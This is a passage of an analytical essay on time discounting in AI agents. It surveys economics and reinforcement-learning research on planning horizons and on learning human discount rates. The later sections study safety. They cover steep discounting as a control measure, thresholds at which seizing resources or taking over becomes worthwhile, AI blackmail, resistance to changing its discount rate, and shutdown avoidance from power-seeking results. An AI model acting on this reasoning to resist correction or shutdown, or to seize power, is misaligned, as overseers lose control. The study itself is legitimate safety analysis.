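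The two kinds of agent also differ in whether they want to edit themselves. Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic agent preferred $30 on Wednesday to $16 on Tuesday until Tuesday came, when its preference reversed. If α is 1 per day and dollars stand for utility, the average estimates of a patient agent with noisy forecasts reverse in the same way. The hyperbolic agent has a reason to lock in its weights on Monday, because its later self wants something different. The patient agent has no such reason, because it wants the same thing on both days and expects to know more on Tuesday. An observer who knew the true amounts could tell it to stick to Monday's choice in this case, but its later estimates will serve it better over all the choices it might face.

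The supporting evidence comes from people and other animals. In one comparison that Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted at all when a foraging task had the same delays. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people made more patient choices about when to do some work if they had an hour to think first. A terminal discount rate that applied equally to all rewards would not explain these differences. It could still explain some of the remaining impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson say that noisy forecasting exists alongside ordinary time preference.

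### When caring about the future takes effort

Some of the same evidence fits a different explanation. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, model a person who can foresee future rewards perfectly well but has to make a mental effort to care about them. They describe this effort as empathy for one's future selves. The person chooses a weight D(t) between 0 and 1 for each future period so as to maximize

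Σ [D(t)·u(x_t) − φ_t(D(t))]

Here u(x_t) is the utility of what the person will have in period t, and φ_t is the cognitive cost of giving that period the chosen weight. Noor and Takeoka also limit the total cost to at most K, which they did not do in an earlier version of their model.

For example, let φ_t(D) be 50t·D². If the limit K doesn't bind, the person increases D(t) until the effort of raising it further would exceed the gain, so D(t) = u(x_t)/(100t). A reward of 30 units one period away then gets a weight of 0.3, and a reward of 60 units gets 0.6. This reproduces a common finding that people are more patient about larger rewards.

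Once K binds, caring more about one period means caring less about another. Someone may prefer $300 in two periods to $100 now. If both options also include $200 next period, the same person may choose the $100, because some of the effort of caring about the $300 shifts to the $200. No fixed discount function can produce this change, since the $200 would add the same value to both options.

In this model, greater mental capacity can increase the weight given to the future, much as Tyler expected, but it does not always lead to more saving. In a three-period example, Noor and Takeoka show that a person who foresees the choices of later selves may save less when all the selves gain capacity, because the conflict between them can worsen.

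Both pairs of economists cite Peters and Büchel's experiments, in which people discounted less after vividly imagining future events. Imagining an event could make its value clearer, as Gabaix and Laibson's model implies, or make it easier to care about, as Noor and Takeoka's does. Better forecasts require computation, so limited computing power gives a machine a reason to respond less to distant events. But multiplying a utility by 1 takes no more computation than multiplying it by 0.5, so caring more about distant events would be harder for a machine only if its designers or its training made it so.

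### Learning how far ahead to plan

Gabaix and Laibson's agent knows how noisy its forecasts are, but an artificial agent usually has to estimate this from experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that plan with a model of the world built from limited data. They distinguished the evaluation discount factor, which determines how much a delayed reward really counts, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

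Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities and noisy rewards. The evaluation factor was always 0.99. For each environment, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory contained ten random actions. An agent estimated the environment from a data set and planned with each of 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The researchers then measured how much reward each plan lost in the true environment.

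The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.40 and 0.65. By the common measure 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 0.65 gives a horizon of about three steps, while the 0.99 used for evaluation gives 100. Agents that planned with 0.99 did worse, even when evaluated at 0.99, than agents that planned with the best lower factor, although computing time was not a constraint.

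The cause is overfitting, in which a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. With a planning factor of zero, only one plan can look best once the rewards are known: take the largest immediate reward. With a factor close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans in a ten-state environment could look best, depending on where the agent thinks its actions lead. The more plans an agent can choose from, the likelier it is that a bad one will look good by luck. Jiang and colleagues proved the following bound for the case where the rewards are known:

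loss ≤ (γ_e − γ)R/[(1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²]·√[ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)]

γ_e is the evaluation factor, γ is the planning factor and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of plans that could look best at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term measures the loss from planning too short a distance ahead, and it disappears when γ reaches γ_e. The second term measures the loss from relying on a poor model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

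More computing power had a similar effect when the agent had an accurate simulator but too many possible futures to examine. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a search method that samples possible futures, on a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

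An agent can choose its planning factor without knowing the true environment. Jiang and colleagues did this by cross-validation, with the agent building a model from part of its data and testing its plans on a model built from the rest. The chosen factor changed with the size of the data set, and at each size the loss stayed close to that of the best fixed factor. This is a working version of what Tyler proposed, at least for small problems. The method can favour short-sighted plans when data is scarce, because a model built from few observations makes the world look more predictable than it is.

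With unlimited data, the best planning factor equals the evaluation factor. An agent with a terminal γ of 0.95 can therefore learn to plan only as far ahead as 0.95 allows. Tyler's agent has an evaluation factor of 1, so better information can keep extending its horizon.

Later researchers found other circumstances that affect the best horizon. *POMRL* (2022) finds that knowledge from earlier tasks lengthens the best horizon, as extra data does. The agent in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns to estimate how large its model's errors are in each situation and sets its horizon there accordingly. It learned more efficiently than the methods the researchers compared it with.

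Poor sensors can also make a shorter horizon better. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the largest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With slight noise, agents with smaller factors could do better, and with heavy noise none of the agents learned the task. An agent that installed better sensors might therefore do best with a longer horizon, even with the same computer.

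Short-sighted planning can also prevent an agent from getting the information it needs to plan further ahead. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with an agent that also values reducing uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically on tasks that required several observations, because the horizon was too short for the later observations to count. With a factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a slot-machine task. An agent that shortens its horizon because it knows little may never gather enough data to lengthen it. Tyler's agent should therefore assess the value of new information separately, over a longer period than it uses for its other plans.

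The agent also needs the right measure of its own accuracy. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a learned world model whose errors in predicting the next step differed by a factor of seven. At short planning horizons, the versions that predicted better also planned better. At the longer horizon, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions because they overshot their targets. Three versions are too few to establish the cause, and they differed in how much past information they used. But an agent that extended its horizon whenever its next-step predictions improved would have made a serious mistake here.

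### Whether limited search is a kind of discounting

These results help with the dispute between Tyler and Perplexed over chess programs. Perplexed said that a win counts the same whenever it comes. Tyler replied that chess computers prefer to win in 20 moves rather than 100. He added that their values are more complicated than winning, since IBM's Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of about 8,000 parts.

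Perplexed also argued that limited computing power shouldn't make an agent look less far ahead, because the agent can switch to a rougher method that still estimates the whole future. People who added up only the next few years' pleasure would never endure school for the sake of a higher income later. Tyler answered that a machine with a million cycles a second can't examine a game of go 150 moves deep, however much it cares about the result, and has to compromise on both the depth and the breadth of its search.

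Perplexed and Tyler were partly thinking of different problems. Perplexed had in mind cases like the go player in the coffee shop, where a formula gives the player's prospects for any future year. Tyler granted that extra computing power doesn't help with some kinds of uncertainty, but said it helps with many of the problems people want machines to solve. Perplexed objected that standard decision theory assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Tyler thought a working program with limited resources was a good enough model of such an agent.

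Gabaix and Laibson's result undermines Perplexed's claim that agents fail to predict the future because they are already indifferent to it. Their agent cares about the future and, as Perplexed recommended, makes rough, unbiased estimates of distant events instead of ignoring them, yet it still behaves as if it discounted. Perplexed was nevertheless right to distinguish this behavior from terminal discounting. An agent that neglects a distant reward only because it forecasts poorly will pursue that reward once it can forecast it accurately, but an agent that neglects it because of terminal discounting will not.

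### Testing for a terminal preference

Tyler's fuller test for terminal discounting was to subtract the discounting that an agent's circumstances justify and treat any remainder as terminal. His opponent accepted this test. When the opponent suggested that, under reasonable assumptions, all rational agents discount equally for catastrophe, Tyler pointed out that a motorcycle racer and a nun face different risks.

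Noisy forecasts make that remainder easy to misread. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard discounting model to their patient agent's choices. The scientist recovers the curve 1/(1 + αt) exactly but mistakes it for the agent's time preference.

Suppose an agent has no terminal discounting, a hazard rate of 1% a year and a noise ratio α of 0.05. It gives an outcome ten years away an average weight of e^(−0.1)/1.5, or 0.60. A tester who allows only for the hazard will find an unexplained weight of 0.67 and conclude that the agent has a terminal discount rate of about 4% a year. At a delay of 50 years, the same calculation gives about 2.5%. The falling rate is a reason to doubt the tester's conclusion, since a constant terminal rate would give the same answer at both delays. But a terminal preference could also be hyperbolic, so the shape of the curve can't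 show whether the agent has one.

A better test would also remove the noise by telling the agent exactly what each reward is worth and making sure it believes this. If the unexplained discounting then disappears, it came from poor forecasting. If it remains after the tester also allows for the hazard and for anything the agent could gain by investing an early reward, it is probably terminal. This would be easier with an artificial agent in a simulated environment, where the tester sets the risks and rewards, than with the people Tyler had in mind.

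### What the agent's preferences must supply

An agent can calculate its risks and forecasting errors, but it has to start from terminal preferences that still give definite answers when it discounts very little. Tyler thought instrumental discounting protected agents very effectively from Perplexed's infinite sums. A known, constant hazard does protect them, but the hyperbolic curves above don't. With α = 0.1, a constant stream of 1 unit a year has a total weight of about 24 over the first century, 46 over the first millennium and 115 over the first million years, and the total grows without limit. An agent that is unsure of its hazard rate, and can't rule out rates arbitrarily close to zero, has the same problem.

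The agent's preferences might avoid this problem by covering only a finite period, or the agent might use a rule for comparing endless futures. One such rule relies on what Lefebvre and Durand call the Blackwell discount factor, a value below 1 above which the best plan stops changing. Such a value always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions, and an agent can adopt that plan as its undiscounted choice. The rule correctly ranks 2 units a year for ever above 1 unit a year, although both totals are infinite. It fails in the stopping problem with payoffs of t/(t + 1), which has a new state every year, because the best year to stop keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

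Designers must also specify how an outcome's value depends on when it happens. Suppose they tell an agent that they want a world without malaria. If the agent's terminal preference is only that the disease disappear at some point, its only reason to hurry is the chance that it will fail if it waits. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the project's expected value by about 1%, and the loss shrinks further as the agent makes itself safer. If its preferences instead count every death from malaria equally, whenever it happens, each year of delay adds that year's deaths to the total. The agent then has a strong reason to act soon, even without a discount rate and however safe it becomes.

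## An agent that learns its discount rate from people

Perplexed proposed that designers give the AI one basic instruction, which was to build its values from an empirical model of what humanity wants. They would not set a permanent discount rate, whether zero or anything else. People discount the future, so the AI would acquire a discount rate from them. That rate would be part of its terminal preferences even though nobody had written it in. It would change as people were born, died and lived longer, or if they uploaded their minds to computers and ran at different speeds.

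This AI's decision horizon would grow if people became more patient, or if the AI found that it had underestimated their patience. Faster computers alone would not extend it, but greater capability could do so indirectly. If the AI's medical research doubled the human lifespan, for example, people might care more about the next century, and so would the AI.

### What people would want on reflection

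Perplexed had in mind some version of coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for AI that Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows where it is should hand him box B.

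LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would do something similar for everyone. It would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

Tyler expected most human short-sightedness to disappear in the process. He pointed out that Yudkowsky favoured little discounting beyond the instrumental kind, and thought wiser people would give up the rest.

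The diamond example only partly supports Tyler. A woman who neglects her pension because she has never worked out how much she will need resembles Fred, and better information would change her choice. Another woman may have done the calculation and still prefer to spend the money now. More knowledge would not change her mind, although she might become more patient if that is the kind of person she wishes to be. People might also fail to converge on any rate, and then Tyler could not claim zero as the result, because zero requires agreement as much as 5% does.

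### Serving impatient people without being impatient

Tyler also argued that a machine can respect human impatience without being impatient itself. If it wants for people what they want for themselves, it will deliver benefits when they want them. He called this a "moral mirror". Similarly, a gardener who loves slow-growing oaks can plant poplars for a client who wants shade within five years.

He was answering Perplexed, who thought that a machine should discount human welfare at the same rate as people do, because otherwise it could blackmail them. Suppose people have a discount factor γ of 0.99 per year, the machine has 0.95, and the machine threatens to cause 100 units of harm to people in 60 years. People would give up as much as 55 units today to prevent this. The machine also cares about their welfare, but after discounting it counts the harm as only 4.6 units, so it would lose little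 by carrying out the threat. A machine more patient than people could instead threaten to delay benefits that they want soon. A moral mirror would count the harm as 55 units, as people do, and so would lose much more by carrying out the threat.

A machine that shares people's discount rate can treat future generations very differently from one that serves their preferences. At a shared rate of 5%, the machine gives the welfare of people living a century from now about 0.6% of full weight, whereas a machine that serves each person's preferences about her own life can count future people fully and apply the 5% only within each life. But some people also have preferences about the lives of others. Perplexed cared slightly less about a family's clean water the later the family would have it, and a machine that served that preference too would neglect later generations.

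A machine that adopts people's discount rate may also resist changing it later. Suppose it learns γ = 0.95 from people today and expects them to reach 0.99 within ten years. Like the earlier agent that declined a rewrite from 0.95 to 0.99, it will count the change as a loss when judged by its current discount rate. It therefore has a reason to keep its rate fixed, or even to discourage people from becoming more patient.

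The changing rate that Perplexed wanted is therefore not time-consistent, and an AI that can edit itself might remove it. The designers could prevent that by telling the AI to give the people of each year what they prefer. From the start, it would then use a discount factor of 0.99 for choices in year 10.

In Yudkowsky's design, the extrapolated people would have more direct control. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that humanity's volition would determine the AI's code, and might replace the AI with something else, rather than being something external for an independent AI to satisfy. Those people could therefore set the AI's discount rate and later change it.

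### Inferring a discount rate from choices

Each of these designs requires the AI to learn how people discount. People's choices depend on their beliefs and on what they find rewarding, as well as on their impatience.

Ruth has no terminal discounting, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that a payment due in a year will never arrive. Omar is certain that it will arrive, but he has a terminal γ of 0.9. Both receive the same two offers, and both have utility proportional to money.

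| Offer | Ruth's value of waiting | Omar's value of waiting | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 today or $100 in a year | 90% chance of 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | Wait |
| $95 today or $100 in a year | 90% chance of 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | Take the $95 |

An observer can conclude that each of them gives next year's payment a weight between 0.80 and 0.95, but can't tell how much of the reduction is due to impatience. Testing longer delays won't help if Ruth expects the same risk every year, because both will then weight a payment t years away by 0.9^t. A third person might make the same choices because she expects to be richer next year and to get 10% less benefit from each dollar.

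Once the AI can guarantee the payment, Ruth will prefer the $100, while Omar will still prefer the $95. An AI that mistook Ruth for Omar would give an outcome 50 years away about 0.5% of its full weight, although Ruth would give it full weight if she knew it was safe. An AI that copied people's observed discounting would turn their fears into terminal preferences of its own. It would keep discounting after it had removed the dangers, which is the fault Tyler found in fixed rates.

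### What an algorithm can learn from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an agent's behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Programmers often choose the agent's discount factor in advance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the factor must be exactly right to guarantee the right plans, but presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to similar ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct factor does not guarantee similar plans.

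The explanation uses an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at one place on the way. In a version with invented numbers, the direct route is worth 1 unit, and the detour brings one reward immediately and another a step later.

| Rewards on the detour | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| −95, then 102 | 1.90 | 0.88 |

An agent with γ = 0.95 behaves the same way under either set of rewards, so its behaviour can't show which set is correct. But someone who plans with γ = 0.94 should take the detour under the first set and the direct route under the second. Even if the two discount factors are much closer together, large enough rewards will produce the same disagreement.

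Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all plans identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. An algorithm can't guarantee an error below 0.5 unless the discount factor it assumes is exactly right. Nor can it guarantee this if it is even slightly wrong about where the agent's actions lead. Assuming that Ruth trusted the payment would be a mistake about where her actions lead.

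This theorem concerns the worst case. Rewards of −95 and 102 are a strange explanation for a mild preference, and a well-designed algorithm might reject them. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such candidates could help, as long as the true rewards are not excluded too. They also note that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so a designer can't just look up the right number.

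Hyperbolic discounting adds another difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a hyperbolic discounter who is thinking of joining a gym. Before joining, she judges that joining and exercising is worthwhile, but once she has joined she would rather go home.

What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. If she sticks to her original plan, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she joins and goes home. If she does foresee it but can't bind herself, she never joins. An algorithm therefore needs an accurate model of how she deals with her inconsistency before it can infer what she values.

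Even with unlimited observation, an algorithm that knows this may be unable to learn enough about a person's rewards to tell what the person should do under a different discount function. Skalse and Abate proved this for noisy versions of these three kinds of decision-maker in tasks of limited length. In nearly every such task, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but call for different plans under exponential discounting. The exception is when both discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away. This is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition, because a wiser version of a person might well discount differently, and the AI would have to predict that version's choices from the present person's behaviour.

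Comparing several people can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount rates is typically enough, if the observer knows both rates. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), Yao, Pan and colleagues studied the case where the observer doesn't know the rates. They used three small simulated tasks, including one in which experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away.

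With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried was compatible with some reward function. About 40% of these reward functions performed badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted in every task. Each extra expert adds one unknown discount factor but many constraints on the experts' shared rewards.

One of their two learning algorithms recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not the exact values. In one task it estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1. The rewards it learned still worked well on new tasks, with an average error of at most 0.04 in each of the three, so a wrong discount factor is not always as harmful as the worst case suggests.

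But these experts all wanted the same things, and the algorithm had an exact model of where every action led. It also assumed that the experts knew where every action led. If the payment was in fact safe, such an algorithm would wrongly treat Ruth's doubts as impatience.

### Combining people who discount differently

An AI that knew everyone's discount rate would still have to combine them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with a single agent that values play and work. Each turn of play is worth 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5 per turn, and each turn of work is worth 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

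| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. On the next turn the agent faces the same four options, so if it makes a new plan, it will again play once and put off work until the following turn. It never starts work and ends up following the worst plan in the table, even though each of its two aims uses a consistent exponential rate.

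The same problem affects a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who discount at different rates. Pitis proved that no fixed way of combining their preferences can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- The robot maximises expected utility.
- It is time-consistent.
- It is indifferent between two plans whenever Alice and Bob both are.
- Both people's preferences make a difference to it, and the method works whatever those preferences are.

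The proof starts with two plans that Alice values equally but Bob does not. The robot's preference between them depends only on Bob's, so to stay consistent it must discount at his rate. The same reasoning, applied to two plans that only Bob values equally, shows that the robot must discount at Alice's rate. It can do both only if the two rates are equal.

Pitis lets the weight of each aim depend on what has already happened. After every turn, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor, so it has to remember only one extra number for each aim. After one turn of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. An agent that foresaw its own procrastination and could edit its code would have a reason to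 add this rule itself.

This solution gradually gives more influence to whoever is most patient. Suppose the robot starts by giving a weight of 1 each to Alice, whose γ is 0.95 per year, and Bob, whose γ is 0.99. After 50 years, Alice's weight falls to 0.077 and Bob's to 0.605, so Bob has 89% of the total. The robot's combined discount factor for the next year rises from 0.97 to about 0.985 over the same period and continues to approach 0.99. Its horizon therefore lengthens even if neither person becomes more patient and the robot becomes no more capable.

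Alice might reasonably object that the robot is following an old calculation instead of listening to her. Pitis shares this concern, because under perfect consistency the preferences of the first moment determine everything that follows. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weight combines the accumulated weight (with share η, or eta) and a fresh weight based on present preferences (with share 1 − η).

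He tested this on the procrastinating agent by letting its preferences change. Over the first ten turns, it went from wanting to play constantly to wanting to play once every ten turns.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first turn's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 turns, then every 10 turns | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 turns, then plays every 10 turns | 3.105 |
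| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 turns, then plays every 10 turns | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the agent eventually adopts its new preferences and loses only 0.002 by its original standard. The loss is small because the original preferences give little weight to anything more than 50 turns away. An AI that learned from people could use the same method to follow changes in their patience, but someone would have to choose η, which determines how quickly the AI follows those changes.

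Pitis also observes that the conflict would disappear if an objective time preference existed that an AI could apply to everyone. Tyler's rate of zero is an obvious candidate. If reflection removed people's impatience, as he expected, they would all arrive at that rate and the AI would have no differences to reconcile. But if some people remained impatient after reflection, an AI that used zero for everyone would override preferences that its designers had told it to learn.

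## Agents made short-sighted for safety

Tyler's discount rate of zero would let a machine plan as far ahead as its abilities allowed. That is an advantage if its goals are right, but if its designers got them wrong, it has more time to carry out plans that people would want to stop. Some researchers and forum writers have therefore proposed short-sightedness as a safety measure.

### Controlling a machine through incentives

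One commenter in the LessWrong debate pointed out that people who discount at 1% a year will leave almost the entire future to agents with lower rates. An opponent of Tyler's had already thought of this and therefore wanted designers to hard-wire AIs with "a rather steep discount rate". The opponent thought very patient agents were extremely hard to control through market incentives, whereas impatient ones have little interest in investing.

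An asset that pays 1 unit a year forever is worth 1/ρ to an agent with discount rate ρ, which is 100 units at 1% a year and 1 unit at 100%. If other buyers discount at 5%, the asset will sell for about 20. The agent that discounts at 1% therefore buys such assets and may eventually need nothing from anyone, while the agent that discounts at 100% sells its assets, spends the proceeds, and has to keep working for people to get more.

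Tyler thought this was the wrong way to control a machine, because the machine would soon hold all the bargaining power. It could become more powerful than people and would then probably get its way however it discounted, so its goals had to match people's from the start. The opponent replied that programming a machine and then letting it run is not control. If people's desires change, they will need something to offer the machine in return for work they had not foreseen. A pat on the head would be enough, provided that only people could supply it and that the machine discounted future pats too steeply to scheme for more. Tyler answered that a superintelligence threatened with punishment would probably find a way to take away people's means of punishing it.

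A steep rate also weakens delayed incentives. At ρ = 10, a penalty a year away has less than 0.01% of the weight of an immediate one, so people would have to reward and punish the machine promptly. The steep rate also can't apply to everything the machine values. As the opponent recognised, a machine that discounted human welfare more steeply than people do could blackmail them.

### A half-life of one second

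A later LessWrong post proposed a steep discount rate for the narrower purpose of testing early versions of an AGI safely. The system's half-life of utility, the delay after which an outcome loses half its weight, would be much shorter than a person's. In the post's example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips could start taking over the world with a ten-minute phone call. The takeover would yield octillions of paperclips, but not for half a year, so the system skips the call and makes paperclips the ordinary way.

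One estimate of how steep the rate must be starts from the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10^27 grams. Control of the planet might be worth about 10^30 paperclips, allowing some extra for being left undisturbed. Since 10^30 is roughly 2^100, a takeover that needs more than 100 half-lives is worth less than one paperclip now. With a half-life of one second, the system would ignore any takeover that took longer than about 100 seconds.

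A reader objected that a competent AGI would notice that this artificial limit was thwarting its goals and would remove it. The author replied that the discount rate was part of the AI's goals, so the AI would have no motive to remove it. This reply uses Omohundro's argument for goal preservation to explain why a safety measure would stay in place. The argument works for exponential discounting but not for hyperbolic discounting, as the author worked out during the discussion.

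The proposal also included lengthening the half-life gradually as people became more confident in the system. An agent that preserves its goals would normally resist this, but an agent with a half-life of one second gives tomorrow almost no weight, so it has practically no reason to prepare today against a change its designers will make tomorrow. It might still resist in the last few seconds before the change, so the designers would need a method it could not block that quickly.

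Other replies identified dangers that a short half-life leaves in place:

- The system may do immediate harm. One commenter imagined it throwing a brick because it wanted to throw one, without caring that the brick would hit someone's face two seconds later.
- A long plan may cost nothing to start. If the phone call costs a millionth of a paperclip, the safe limit rises by only 20 seconds, because a million is about 2^20. If the call costs nothing at all, the system has no reason not to make it, however distant the payoff.
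- Short plans can add up. If gaining power and making paperclips are the same activity, the system's power will grow as a by-product. If it must choose between them, it will put off making paperclips only if its power more than doubles every second.
- The system may chase absurdly large rewards. Even a tiny chance of sending 10^30 paperclips back in time could outweigh an ordinary day's work.

The commenter who raised the last three dangers suggested combining a short half-life with other limits, including a utility function that reaches its maximum at ten paperclips. Then no plan that takes longer than about 3.3 half-lives could be worth as much as one paperclip now. The commenter thought such a system would probably not destroy the world, but doubted that testing it would be useful, because anyone who understood it well enough to call it safe might have little left to learn by turning it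 on.

Competition is a separate problem, because it does not require the agent to change its mind. The reader who had expected the AGI to remove its limit also suggested later that a system doing less than it could would lose out to one without the limit, but admitted they could not make the argument clearly. One version of the argument involves investment. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, earn 5% a year on it, and each spend a yearly share equal to their discount rate. (This is the best plan if utility is the logarithm of spending.) An agent that discounts at 1% then grows richer by about 4% a year, while the wealth of one that discounts at 5% stays constant. After a century, the patient agent owns 98% of their combined wealth.

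This argument matters more for systems that companies sell than for laboratory prototypes, which don't have to compete for wealth. Customers may prefer an assistant that can plan a year's work. The planning horizon of AI systems in general could then lengthen even if no single system changed its discount rate.

### When seizing resources is worthwhile

Whether a steep rate prevents a takeover depends on how long the takeover lasts and how much it yields. Suppose that seizing some resources costs an agent 1 unit of utility now and then yields b units a year for ever, starting after d years. At a discount rate of ρ, the stream is worth b·e^(−ρd)/ρ today. The agent therefore gains by seizing the resources if

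b > ρ·e^(ρd)

The table gives the smallest yield b that makes the seizure worthwhile.

| Discount rate ρ per year | Half-life | Delay of one day | Delay of one year | Delay of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 8 months | 1.0 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 25 days | 10.3 | 220,000 | 2.7 × 10^44 |

A steep discount rate works very well against plans that take ten years but poorly against those that take a day. It can also fail if the yield is large. At ρ = 10, an agent that expects a million units a year will accept a delay of up to 14 months, and every further thousandfold increase in yield adds about eight months.

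Self-improvement can change both numbers. Suppose an agent with ρ = 10 would need a year to seize resources that yield 100 units a year. The plan is worth 0.0005 units today, so the agent doesn't pursue it. If the agent improves enough to finish in a week, the same plan is worth 8.3 units. Its discount rate has not changed, and it still cares about almost nothing beyond the next few months, but it can now complete a takeover within that time.

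A ceiling on utility helps here, as it did for the agents whose growth outpaced their discount rate. If the resources can never yield more than 5 units a year, they are worth at most 0.5 units at ρ = 10, and the agent will not give up 1 unit for them even if it can seize them instantly. But if greater capability reduces the sacrifice to 0.1 units, the agent will again gain from any takeover that takes less than about two months. This supports Tyler's view that power matters more than discounting. The discount rate can't keep the required sacrifice large as the agent improves, so people would have to.

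### Whether impatience prevents power-seeking

The threshold example assumes that the agent has a use for the resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, investigated how often this is true by considering all the goals an agent might have. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions R:

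POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V_R(s, γ) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), which the agent receives just for being in s, and the factor in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

In one of their examples, the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent has shut down and can never leave its state, its power is 1/2 at every discount factor γ. If it can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. If it can visit the other state only every second step, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 when γ is close to 0 to 0.58 when γ is close to 1. A lasting option therefore gives the agent more power than a temporary one only if the agent looks beyond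 the next step.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for every γ, keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as closing them off, but the proof requires exact symmetries that few environments have. Their other results cover many more environments, but only in the limiting case of γ = 1, where an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leads to thousands of other possibilities. The researchers conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 would also tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of anyone else in the environment.

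A simple hypothetical case shows what happens between these extremes. An agent can either shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it gets the same reward at every later step. If it stays on, it spends one step in an intermediate state and then stays permanently in the best of n other states. All the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent does better by staying on is (1 − γ)/2 + γ·n/(n + 1).

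| Discount factor γ per step | 9 other states | 999 other states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 95% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% | 99.9% |

Even when an outcome loses half its weight at each step (γ = 0.5), the agent avoids shutdown for 70% of the possible reward functions. The tendency disappears only at γ = 0, where the agent is as likely to accept shutdown as to avoid it. These percentages also depend on drawing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead, and that real systems rarely learn the optimal policy.

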